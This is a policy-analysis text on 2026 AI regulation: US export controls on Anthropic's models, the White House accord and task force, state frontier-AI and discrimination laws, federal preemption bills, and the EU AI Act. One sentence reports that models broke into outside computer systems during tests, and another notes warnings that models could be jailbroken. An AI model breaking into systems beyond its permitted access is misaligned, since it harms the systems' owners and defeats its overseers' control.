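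Commerce withdrew the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He cited "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on its releases. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a short list of government-approved partners. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

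The episode made the review less voluntary in practice. Kessler warned at the hearing that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignored the June order's process. Developers may still decline a review, but they have seen the government shut down a competitor's product with one letter. Sacks had feared that a future administration would make the review compulsory, and the current one came close to doing so in under two weeks, using a law that the June order does not mention.

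### Security or retaliation?

Anthropic was already in a bitter contract dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security in February 2026. According to Chatham House, no American company had received that label before, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in July. On 5 June, a presidential directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which some experts saw as a response to the same dispute. The June export controls could therefore have been meant to punish or pressure Anthropic, as well as to protect security.

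Some evidence supports this suspicion. The letter went only to Anthropic, although the company said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The White House had also treated GPT-5.5 more gently than Mythos in May. When Trump signed the June order, ten days before the letter, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials might "weaponize" their discretion over models against companies such as Anthropic.

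Other evidence suggests that the security concern was real. Semafor reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that both models could be jailbroken, and that officials worried about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, soon accepted restrictions too. Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries, so at least one part of the defence establishment was willing to rely on the company.

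Commerce lifted the controls after eighteen days, which fits both explanations, since a security problem could have been repaired in that time or pressure could have worked. A technical assessment from before 12 June would be better evidence, especially one that compared Anthropic's models with their rivals. When a committee member asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments but did not describe what it had found.

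The most likely explanation is that the warnings about jailbreaking started the process, and the dispute made officials more willing to give Anthropic an order, whereas they gave OpenAI a request. This difference in treatment may be misleading, though, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree quickly.

### Executives who wanted rules

By late June, some executives at frontier AI companies had turned against Trump's approach, which they might have been expected to welcome. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which executives described the administration's improvised oversight as more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed and said they wanted a formal framework. Since they spoke to a newspaper while negotiating with the government, they may have overstated their preference for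 rules, but the preference is understandable.

Biden's order had not let the government block a model's release. Under the improvised system, a company could not know the threshold, because it was classified, or how long a restriction would last. A competitor with a similar model might face no restriction. A law would limit the government as well as the companies. Anthropic made this argument on 12 June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

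Members of both parties made similar complaints at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models eventually, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

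The executives wanted rules to escape arbitrary treatment, which does not require believing that AI is dangerous. They had changed their view of the best policy instrument, but perhaps not their deeper views. This fits the coalition framework's prediction that groups with material interests shift their positions more easily than groups that exist for a cause.

Formalising the review did not make it much more open. The lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues calculate that the June order gave officials until 1 August to design it. The White House finalised the framework that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it still had not published the text by 10 September. Curi's sources say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since put top models through the reviews, and that the Commerce Department manages them. In practice, the department thus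 regained much of the role that the June order had seemed to give the intelligence agencies.

### The September accord

Over the summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it, and have a committee of its board read the results and see that problems are fixed.

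The June order concerned only hacking ability, while the accord also mentions biological and chemical threats and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). But the accord gives the government less to do, because the companies choose and pay the auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Earlier the same day, Trump had said he would "never stifle" the technology.

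The accord was loose enough for both sides of the dispute over regulation to accept. Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as finished and announced that companies were "accepting responsibility". The safety coalition has long demanded outside audits, so it gained something in terms of preference attainment. The industry coalition gained at least as much if the alternative was a law.

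Officials argue that private checks can be as strict as public ones. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office, told Curi that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete. He and others believe that outside audits and reports to a board have serious consequences under securities law, presumably because shareholders can sue a company that conceals a bad audit. But shareholders sue over their own losses, which may be small even when a model does great harm to others.

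### The task force

In October Trump put the administration's scattered AI work under a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson are vice-chairs. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

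On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

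The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also quotes the White House as referring to minimum "internal" standards, so six companies could each adopt different ones. But the public can now check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day, which it could not do under the September text.

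### The testing centre's independence

If companies audit themselves, the government needs its own experts to judge the results. By November, Commerce's testing body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was poorly equipped to do this. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been standing in since. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

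Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

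The centre had also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Ending publication does more damage than the new reporting line, because outsiders could detect political interference in a published assessment by repeating the tests. In the dispute about June, Kessler had cited the centre's work to show that the controls on Anthropic rested on evidence, but without published results neither Anthropic's defenders nor its critics can check his claim.

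### What brought the reviews back?

Mythos best explains why the administration started to act when it did. The urgent meeting with bankers, the restrictions on access and the draft order all followed its announcement within weeks. Multiple streams theory also predicts that officials will use a proposal that already exists, and the June order fits that prediction. The government had been testing models by agreement since 2024, and the order mainly extended this practice and assigned it to new agencies. The export controls fit the theory less well. They relied on an old legal tool, but Semafor describes the resulting system as "being built on the fly", which suggests that officials had no proposal ready.

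A change in policy image explains the content of the order. In 2025 officials spoke of AI mainly as a race, and in 2026 many also began to see the strongest models as weapons for hackers. That is why the order covers only cyber capabilities, why the NSA sets the threshold, and why nothing in the accord or the order serves the civil-rights coalition. But the image changed only partly. Trump invoked the race with China when he dropped the May draft, and Kupor was still saying in October that "we need to win". The venue also changed only partly, since Commerce imposed the export controls and manages the reviews. Punctuated equilibrium predicts large policy changes when image and venue change together. Here both changed only partly, and so did policy, which is consistent with the theory but a weak test of it.

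Sacks's departure fits the timing of the change but explains less of it than Mythos does. He left his post before the drafting began, and he might have stopped the order earlier if he had still worked in the White House every day. But he still attended briefings on it and helped block it from outside. His departure also came so close to the Mythos announcement that their effects are hard to separate. Bessent and Wiles, the main supporters of oversight, had been in office since 2025 without creating such a review, which suggests that Mythos mattered more than his departure.

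Trump's own discretion explains why policy moved unevenly. No coalition controlled him. He abandoned an order hours before he was due to sign it, then signed nearly the same text twelve days later. But discretion alone does not explain why he signed a kind of order he reportedly hates, or why most of the steps after April led towards more checking of AI models. He seems to have decided how weak each measure would be and when it would take effect, while events and officials kept bringing the issue back to him.

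This case is the hardest test of the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that a government will not reverse the core of its own programme. If the core of Trump's 2025 policy was that developers need no federal permission to release a model, the June order and the September accord both preserved it. The letter to Anthropic violated it for 18 days, and no higher authority forced Commerce to send it. Kessler's warning to other developers weakens the defence that the letter was a brief exception aimed at one company, because he presented the same power as a standing reason to cooperate. A clearer result may come in February 2027, when the task force's 120 days end. If the task force recommends compulsory reviews and Trump adopts them, the prediction will have failed.

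## Why does the American fight keep moving between the states and Congress?

Presidents Biden and Trump could set and reverse AI policy by executive order partly because Congress had not set any of its own. By early December 2026, it had passed no law on frontier models or algorithmic discrimination. The safety and civil-rights coalitions therefore took their proposals to state legislatures and won laws in California, New York and Colorado. The industry coalition had little to fear from Congress, so it then asked Congress to override the states.

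### The attraction of the states

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since AI became a political issue, so each can block the other's AI bills. State legislatures can usually act by simple majority, and Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office in California, New York and Colorado. One large state may be enough for the safety coalition, because anyone can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for California.

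The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The paper also finds that 18 reports by state AI committees stressed benefits more than risks. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats favored consumer protection bills more than Republicans did, but the parties did not clearly differ on the rest, which were mostly about economic development. Parinandi thinks the policy entrepreneurs were consumer groups for the consumer laws and large companies for the others.

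Companies had two reasons to want preemption. The first was the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). The association's members wanted the pause, so the figure is better evidence of their position than of the cost. The second reason was that companies would need to win in Congress only once, whereas keeping regulation light without preemption means winning in every large state, year after year.

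### What makes an AI bill partisan

Early state bills on AI often won votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied why in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey of legislators and four case studies. They propose four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool a bill uses, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the issue belongs to.

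A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew replies from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about regulatory tools and particular uses. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies, but both parties were willing to consult academics on specific questions.

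The case studies show the triggers at work:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican legislator wanted proof that software used in pretrial release decisions was free from bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias or called it theoretical. The sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule opening the software's documents to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft it.
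- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, although it contained no means of enforcement.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified.
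- **Colorado, 2022.** A law restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, from the developer Clearview AI and a trade association, spoke against it.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that supporters of regulation used subsystem shopping, which, unlike venue shopping, can happen within a single legislature. In Colorado, combining schools with policing kept the debate over facial recognition from being only about crime. In Idaho, supporters treated the software as a question of how government uses technology. Testimony about a lawsuit over algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, helped them do this.

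The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The response rate was about 2%, and the comparisons between parties rest on roughly 43 Democrats. Nobody from California took part. The two Colorado cases also differ in witnesses, opponents and whether they covered companies or public bodies, so the choice of subsystem may not explain the difference in votes. The Idaho sponsor seems to have changed the argument because the first one was failing, which is closer to improvising than to shopping.

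The researchers also studied only bills that became law, because enacted bills leave fuller records. They acknowledge that this leaves out any bills that partisanship killed. Since every bill in the study passed, even the insurance bill, which set off most of the triggers, the study cannot show whether avoiding them helps a bill pass.

### From duties to disclosure in California and New York

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Developers would have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Safety groups supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor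 Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on all three, and Newsom signed it that September. Companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what goes in it. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

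Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, but between the two bills the text changed more than people's positions did, and it moved closer to what critics wanted. Anthropic went from saying that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs to endorsing SB 53 outright. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53.

The same thing happened in New York. The RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with its own ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An industry-funded super PAC later targeted one of its sponsors, the assembly member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 closely. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, across the states up to June 2026, the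 strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado passed the broadest state law against algorithmic discrimination. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) records that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before the original duty had applied to anyone.

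Whether an AI law takes effect seems to depend more on the type of duty it imposes than on the type of harm it addresses. SB 1047 and Colorado's law both made companies responsible for preventing harm, though of very different kinds, and neither took effect. SB 53 and Illinois's 2019 hiring law, which also address different harms, mainly require disclosure, and both are in force. The type of harm still makes some difference, since Illinois's 2021 amendment also required only disclosure but lost Republican votes because the disclosure was about race.

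Who has to comply also matters. SB 53's main duties fall on a few rich developers, most of which had already published safety frameworks. Colorado's law also applied to employers, lenders, insurers and landlords, which have experienced trade associations in every state capital. They had supplied nearly all the opposition to Colorado's insurance bill in 2021.

Partisanship explains the federal attacks on Colorado's AI law better than it explains what happened within the state, where Democrats passed, delayed and replaced the law. Trump singled out the law in his December 2025 order, arguing that it could force AI models to produce false results, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against it. Those attacks may have influenced the replacement, but they came too late to cause the August 2025 delay.

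Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar pattern in governments' own use of AI. The federal duty to list AI systems outlasted the duty to tell people about them. In North Carolina, duties that make AI systems visible to the state are in effect, but AI-specific ways for people to challenge a decision are still advisory. Disclosure duties may last because they require little. A company can comply with SB 53 by describing what it already does, whereas preventing discrimination requires testing for it and perhaps changing a profitable product.

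### Attempts to block state laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban's supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with 50 votes, as long as each part directly affects the budget (Texas Tribune, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under his first version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund (Reuters, *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban*, 2025).

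Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the ban could affect state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI. According to a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, a clause meant to preserve some state laws saved none of them. But Republican opposition did more damage to the plan. Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that seventeen Republican governors urged the Senate to drop it and "let states function as the laboratories of democracy".

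Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, on a five-year version of the ban that exempted rules on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, calling the language "not acceptable" in a statement quoted by CFO Dive. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The safety coalition was on the winning side, but probably mainly because state officials wanted to protect their own powers and conservatives were worried about children and musicians.

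Supporters tried again that autumn. According to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption in November to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Adams (2025) describes reports that Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were circulating a text. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Fox News that the idea was "controversial", and Congress left it out. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order set up the task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money, as Cruz had tried to do, but without a vote in Congress.

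### A federal standard in exchange

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange for it. Blackburn, whose opposition had defeated the 2025 ban, published a draft of nearly 300 pages that would override state laws. According to MeriTalk, the draft focused on protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". That suggests Blackburn had objected less to preemption itself than to leaving those groups unprotected. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, but left room for state laws protecting children.

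On 4 June, two days after Trump's order on frontier models, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups.

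After seven weeks of talks with critics, the sponsors turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July, joined by Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. It was the main frontier AI bill before Congress that autumn. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it with the two House committees that had received it in July. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills in general as sitting in committee.

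The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers of requirements. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

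The bill is much stricter than the state laws it would override, and closer in some ways to the one that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California law) | RAISE Act (New York law, as amended) | FRONTIER Act (House bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on dangerous models | Developer may not release them | None | None | Commerce secretary may suspend them |
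| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest ordinary fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

Under the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which broadly means a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. If this had been law in June 2026, the government could not lawfully have used an export-control letter to restrict Anthropic's models because of an imminent catastrophe,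 though it might have given a different reason.

The preemption clause is permanent, but it covers only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois measure as targets. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules. States could also keep regulating how businesses use AI, so a law like Colorado's could survive, at least for employers and lenders.

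The narrower clause split the opposition. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that the state laws would end at once, while the market for evaluators would take years to set up. The bill's text partly supports this objection. It gives Commerce up to 180 days to create a system for reporting incidents, so California's and New York's reporting duties could lapse months before a federal duty replaced them. The group also opposed permanent preemption and the decision to leave the initial release of risky models to developers. In their September letter to Senate leaders, safety and consumer groups asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

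In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes sources who considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

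Cruz's involvement looks like subsystem shopping. The senator, who had led the 2025 attempt to stop states regulating AI, said he was now working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. He was still acting through Congress, but the subject had changed from business regulation, which divides the parties, to national security, which divides them less. Civil-rights groups have no equivalent option, because any anti-discrimination bill is likely to raise the questions of race and fairness that split legislators in Illinois and Colorado.

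### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies were also trying to shape the federal standard. Senate negotiators were close to a deal at one point, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted a stricter bill that required companies to disclose risks publicly, but it also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and removing that power would have weakened the bill.

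On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

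Commercial interest is an obvious explanation for the court requirement, but Anthropic also had a recent reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had cut off access to two of its models in June with a single letter. The unlicensed evaluators are harder to explain by commercial interest. Six weeks later Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, so the company either changed its mind or had not considered the draft final.

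### The Federal Trade Commission

An agency can act under existing laws without needing 60 votes in the Senate. In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

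This moved the issue to a new venue, but there is no public evidence that a coalition took it there. The Trump administration had previously wanted the FTC to do the opposite. In its 2025 Action Plan, the administration questioned the commission's Biden-era investigations, and in the December 2025 order it asked the commission to help challenge state laws.

The inquiry may also make disclosure laws stronger than they appear. A company that publishes a safety framework under SB 53 makes public statements about its conduct, and the FTC could treat false ones as deceptive. The commission is better placed to punish a company for breaking its commitments than to decide what those commitments should be.

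### Winning elsewhere, or only later?

By moving to the states, the safety coalition obtained binding duties in California and New York while Congress passed nothing, and Congress then borrowed from those duties. LawAI found the June draft's reporting duties similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with both laws. The FRONTIER Act also uses SB 53's measure of catastrophe, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Such a specific match is strong evidence that state law influenced the federal bill. The bill also brings back the audits that Newsom's veto had stopped, so the veto may only have delayed them.

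The civil-rights coalition gained much less. It won a law in Colorado in 2024, but its opponents got most of what they wanted just by delaying the law until legislators agreed to replace it.

The industry coalition tried a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order without securing a federal law that overrides the states. In 2025 companies hoped to block state rules and accept almost nothing in return. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would get one national standard but would now have to accept audits, licensed evaluators and the possibility of a shutdown. This would benefit companies that mainly wanted uniform rules, at the expense of those that wanted few rules.

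The coalition framework predicts that opponents rarely compromise while one of them has a better venue to try. So far that holds for Congress, where neither bargain had become law by early December. SB 53 is a partial exception, since Anthropic endorsed it while other companies were still hoping Congress would override the states. January will bring a harder test of this prediction, when Democrats take over both chambers. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If that standard resembles the FRONTIER Act, Congress will take over the rules on catastrophic risk, and the fight over hiring and lending software will stay in the states.

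## Why did the EU adopt binding AI rules and then delay some of them?

The European Union adopted the AI Act, a single binding law for all 27 member states, in 2024, whereas the US Congress is still arguing over whether one federal law should replace the states' AI rules. In 2026 the EU postponed the largest part of the Act, the duties on high-risk uses of AI, days before most of them were due to apply, but it left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The main beneficiaries of the delay were manufacturers and employers, and rights groups lost the most.

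### Three institutions, one text

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, then write their own versions. Their negotiators meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve the result. In the Council, a law usually needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments with more than 35% of the population can block it.

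Each institution gives a different coalition a chance to influence the law. The Commission consults widely before it drafts, and it needs technical knowledge that companies have. The Parliament assigned the AI Act jointly to its internal market and civil liberties committees, and the civil liberties committee gave rights groups a natural audience. The same two committees led on the 2026 amendments, according to the Parliament's resolution of 16 June. In the Council, a company can ask its own government to defend it, and interior ministries can speak for the police without lobbying.

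A coalition that loses at one stage of EU lawmaking can try again at the next. But every stage shapes the same regulation, which binds all member states, so the losers can't easily turn to a friendlier national government the way American campaigners turned to California's state government. They can still fight over technical standards, codes of practice and later amendments.

### A product law with a few bans

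In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 instead, consulted the public on it, and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Groups that answered the consultation could shape the law's content, but they can't have caused the decision to legislate, because von der Leyen had already announced it.

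The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a scheme that bans unacceptable uses, puts most of its duties on high-risk ones, requires some openness about limited-risk ones and leaves the rest alone. The proposal's main legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, so the Commission wrote something close to a product safety law, under which a company must show that its system is safe before selling it. Campaigners and some academics objected that this gave too little weight to fundamental rights.

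The political scientist Ronit Justo-Hanani attributes the move to strict rules to a combination of global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the policy preferences of actors within Europe. Regine Paul gives competition a more central role, arguing that the Commission used the language of risk to create a European AI market whose selling point would be trust. Paul analysed a full set of policy documents and interviewed experts from the Commission and its advisory group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*.

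In both accounts, competition is a reason to regulate. Officials in Washington used it in 2025 as a reason to stop regulating, so seeing AI as an economic race doesn't by itself determine which way policy will go. But if politicians adopt strict rules partly to help European companies compete, those rules lose an important defence once the companies call the rules a handicap.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

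A law that sorts AI by use is hard to apply to a model with a very wide range of uses. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein and colleagues, but they were already considering rules for such systems. France had proposed rules on general-purpose AI in the Council in the first half of 2022, and the Council's position of 6 December 2022, which governments had negotiated before ChatGPT appeared, included them. This fits the multiple streams prediction that a proposal exists before its policy window opens, although the Council had left most of the details for later.

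The Parliament went further in June 2023 with a text that required developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, to identify and reduce risks and to test and document their models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a Christian Democrat member, described the reasoning as a "holistic value chain" approach. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't easily correct a bias in that model, so some duties have to fall on the developer.

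In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law cover applications. Two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, held a similar position. Both argued for regulating the uses of models rather than the models themselves, and warned that heavy duties would favour large American competitors.

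The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon.

| Actor | Position in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Rules on applications, not on models | Binding duties on models, with lighter ones for most open models |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, at first without penalties | A voluntary code, backed by legal duties and fines |
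| Parliament | Testing, risk reduction and documentation for all foundation models | Documentation for most models, testing and risk reduction only for the most capable |
| Future of Life Institute | One general-purpose category that includes foundation and generative models | One general-purpose category |

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In late 2023, few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 were thought to exceed the EU threshold.

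The outcome was worse for the three governments than the 2021 proposal, which had no duties on general-purpose models, but they did confine the heaviest duties to a handful of companies, which the Parliament's text had not done. The safety coalition got binding rules on the models it feared most, and it could accept losing similar duties on smaller models more easily than the Parliament could.

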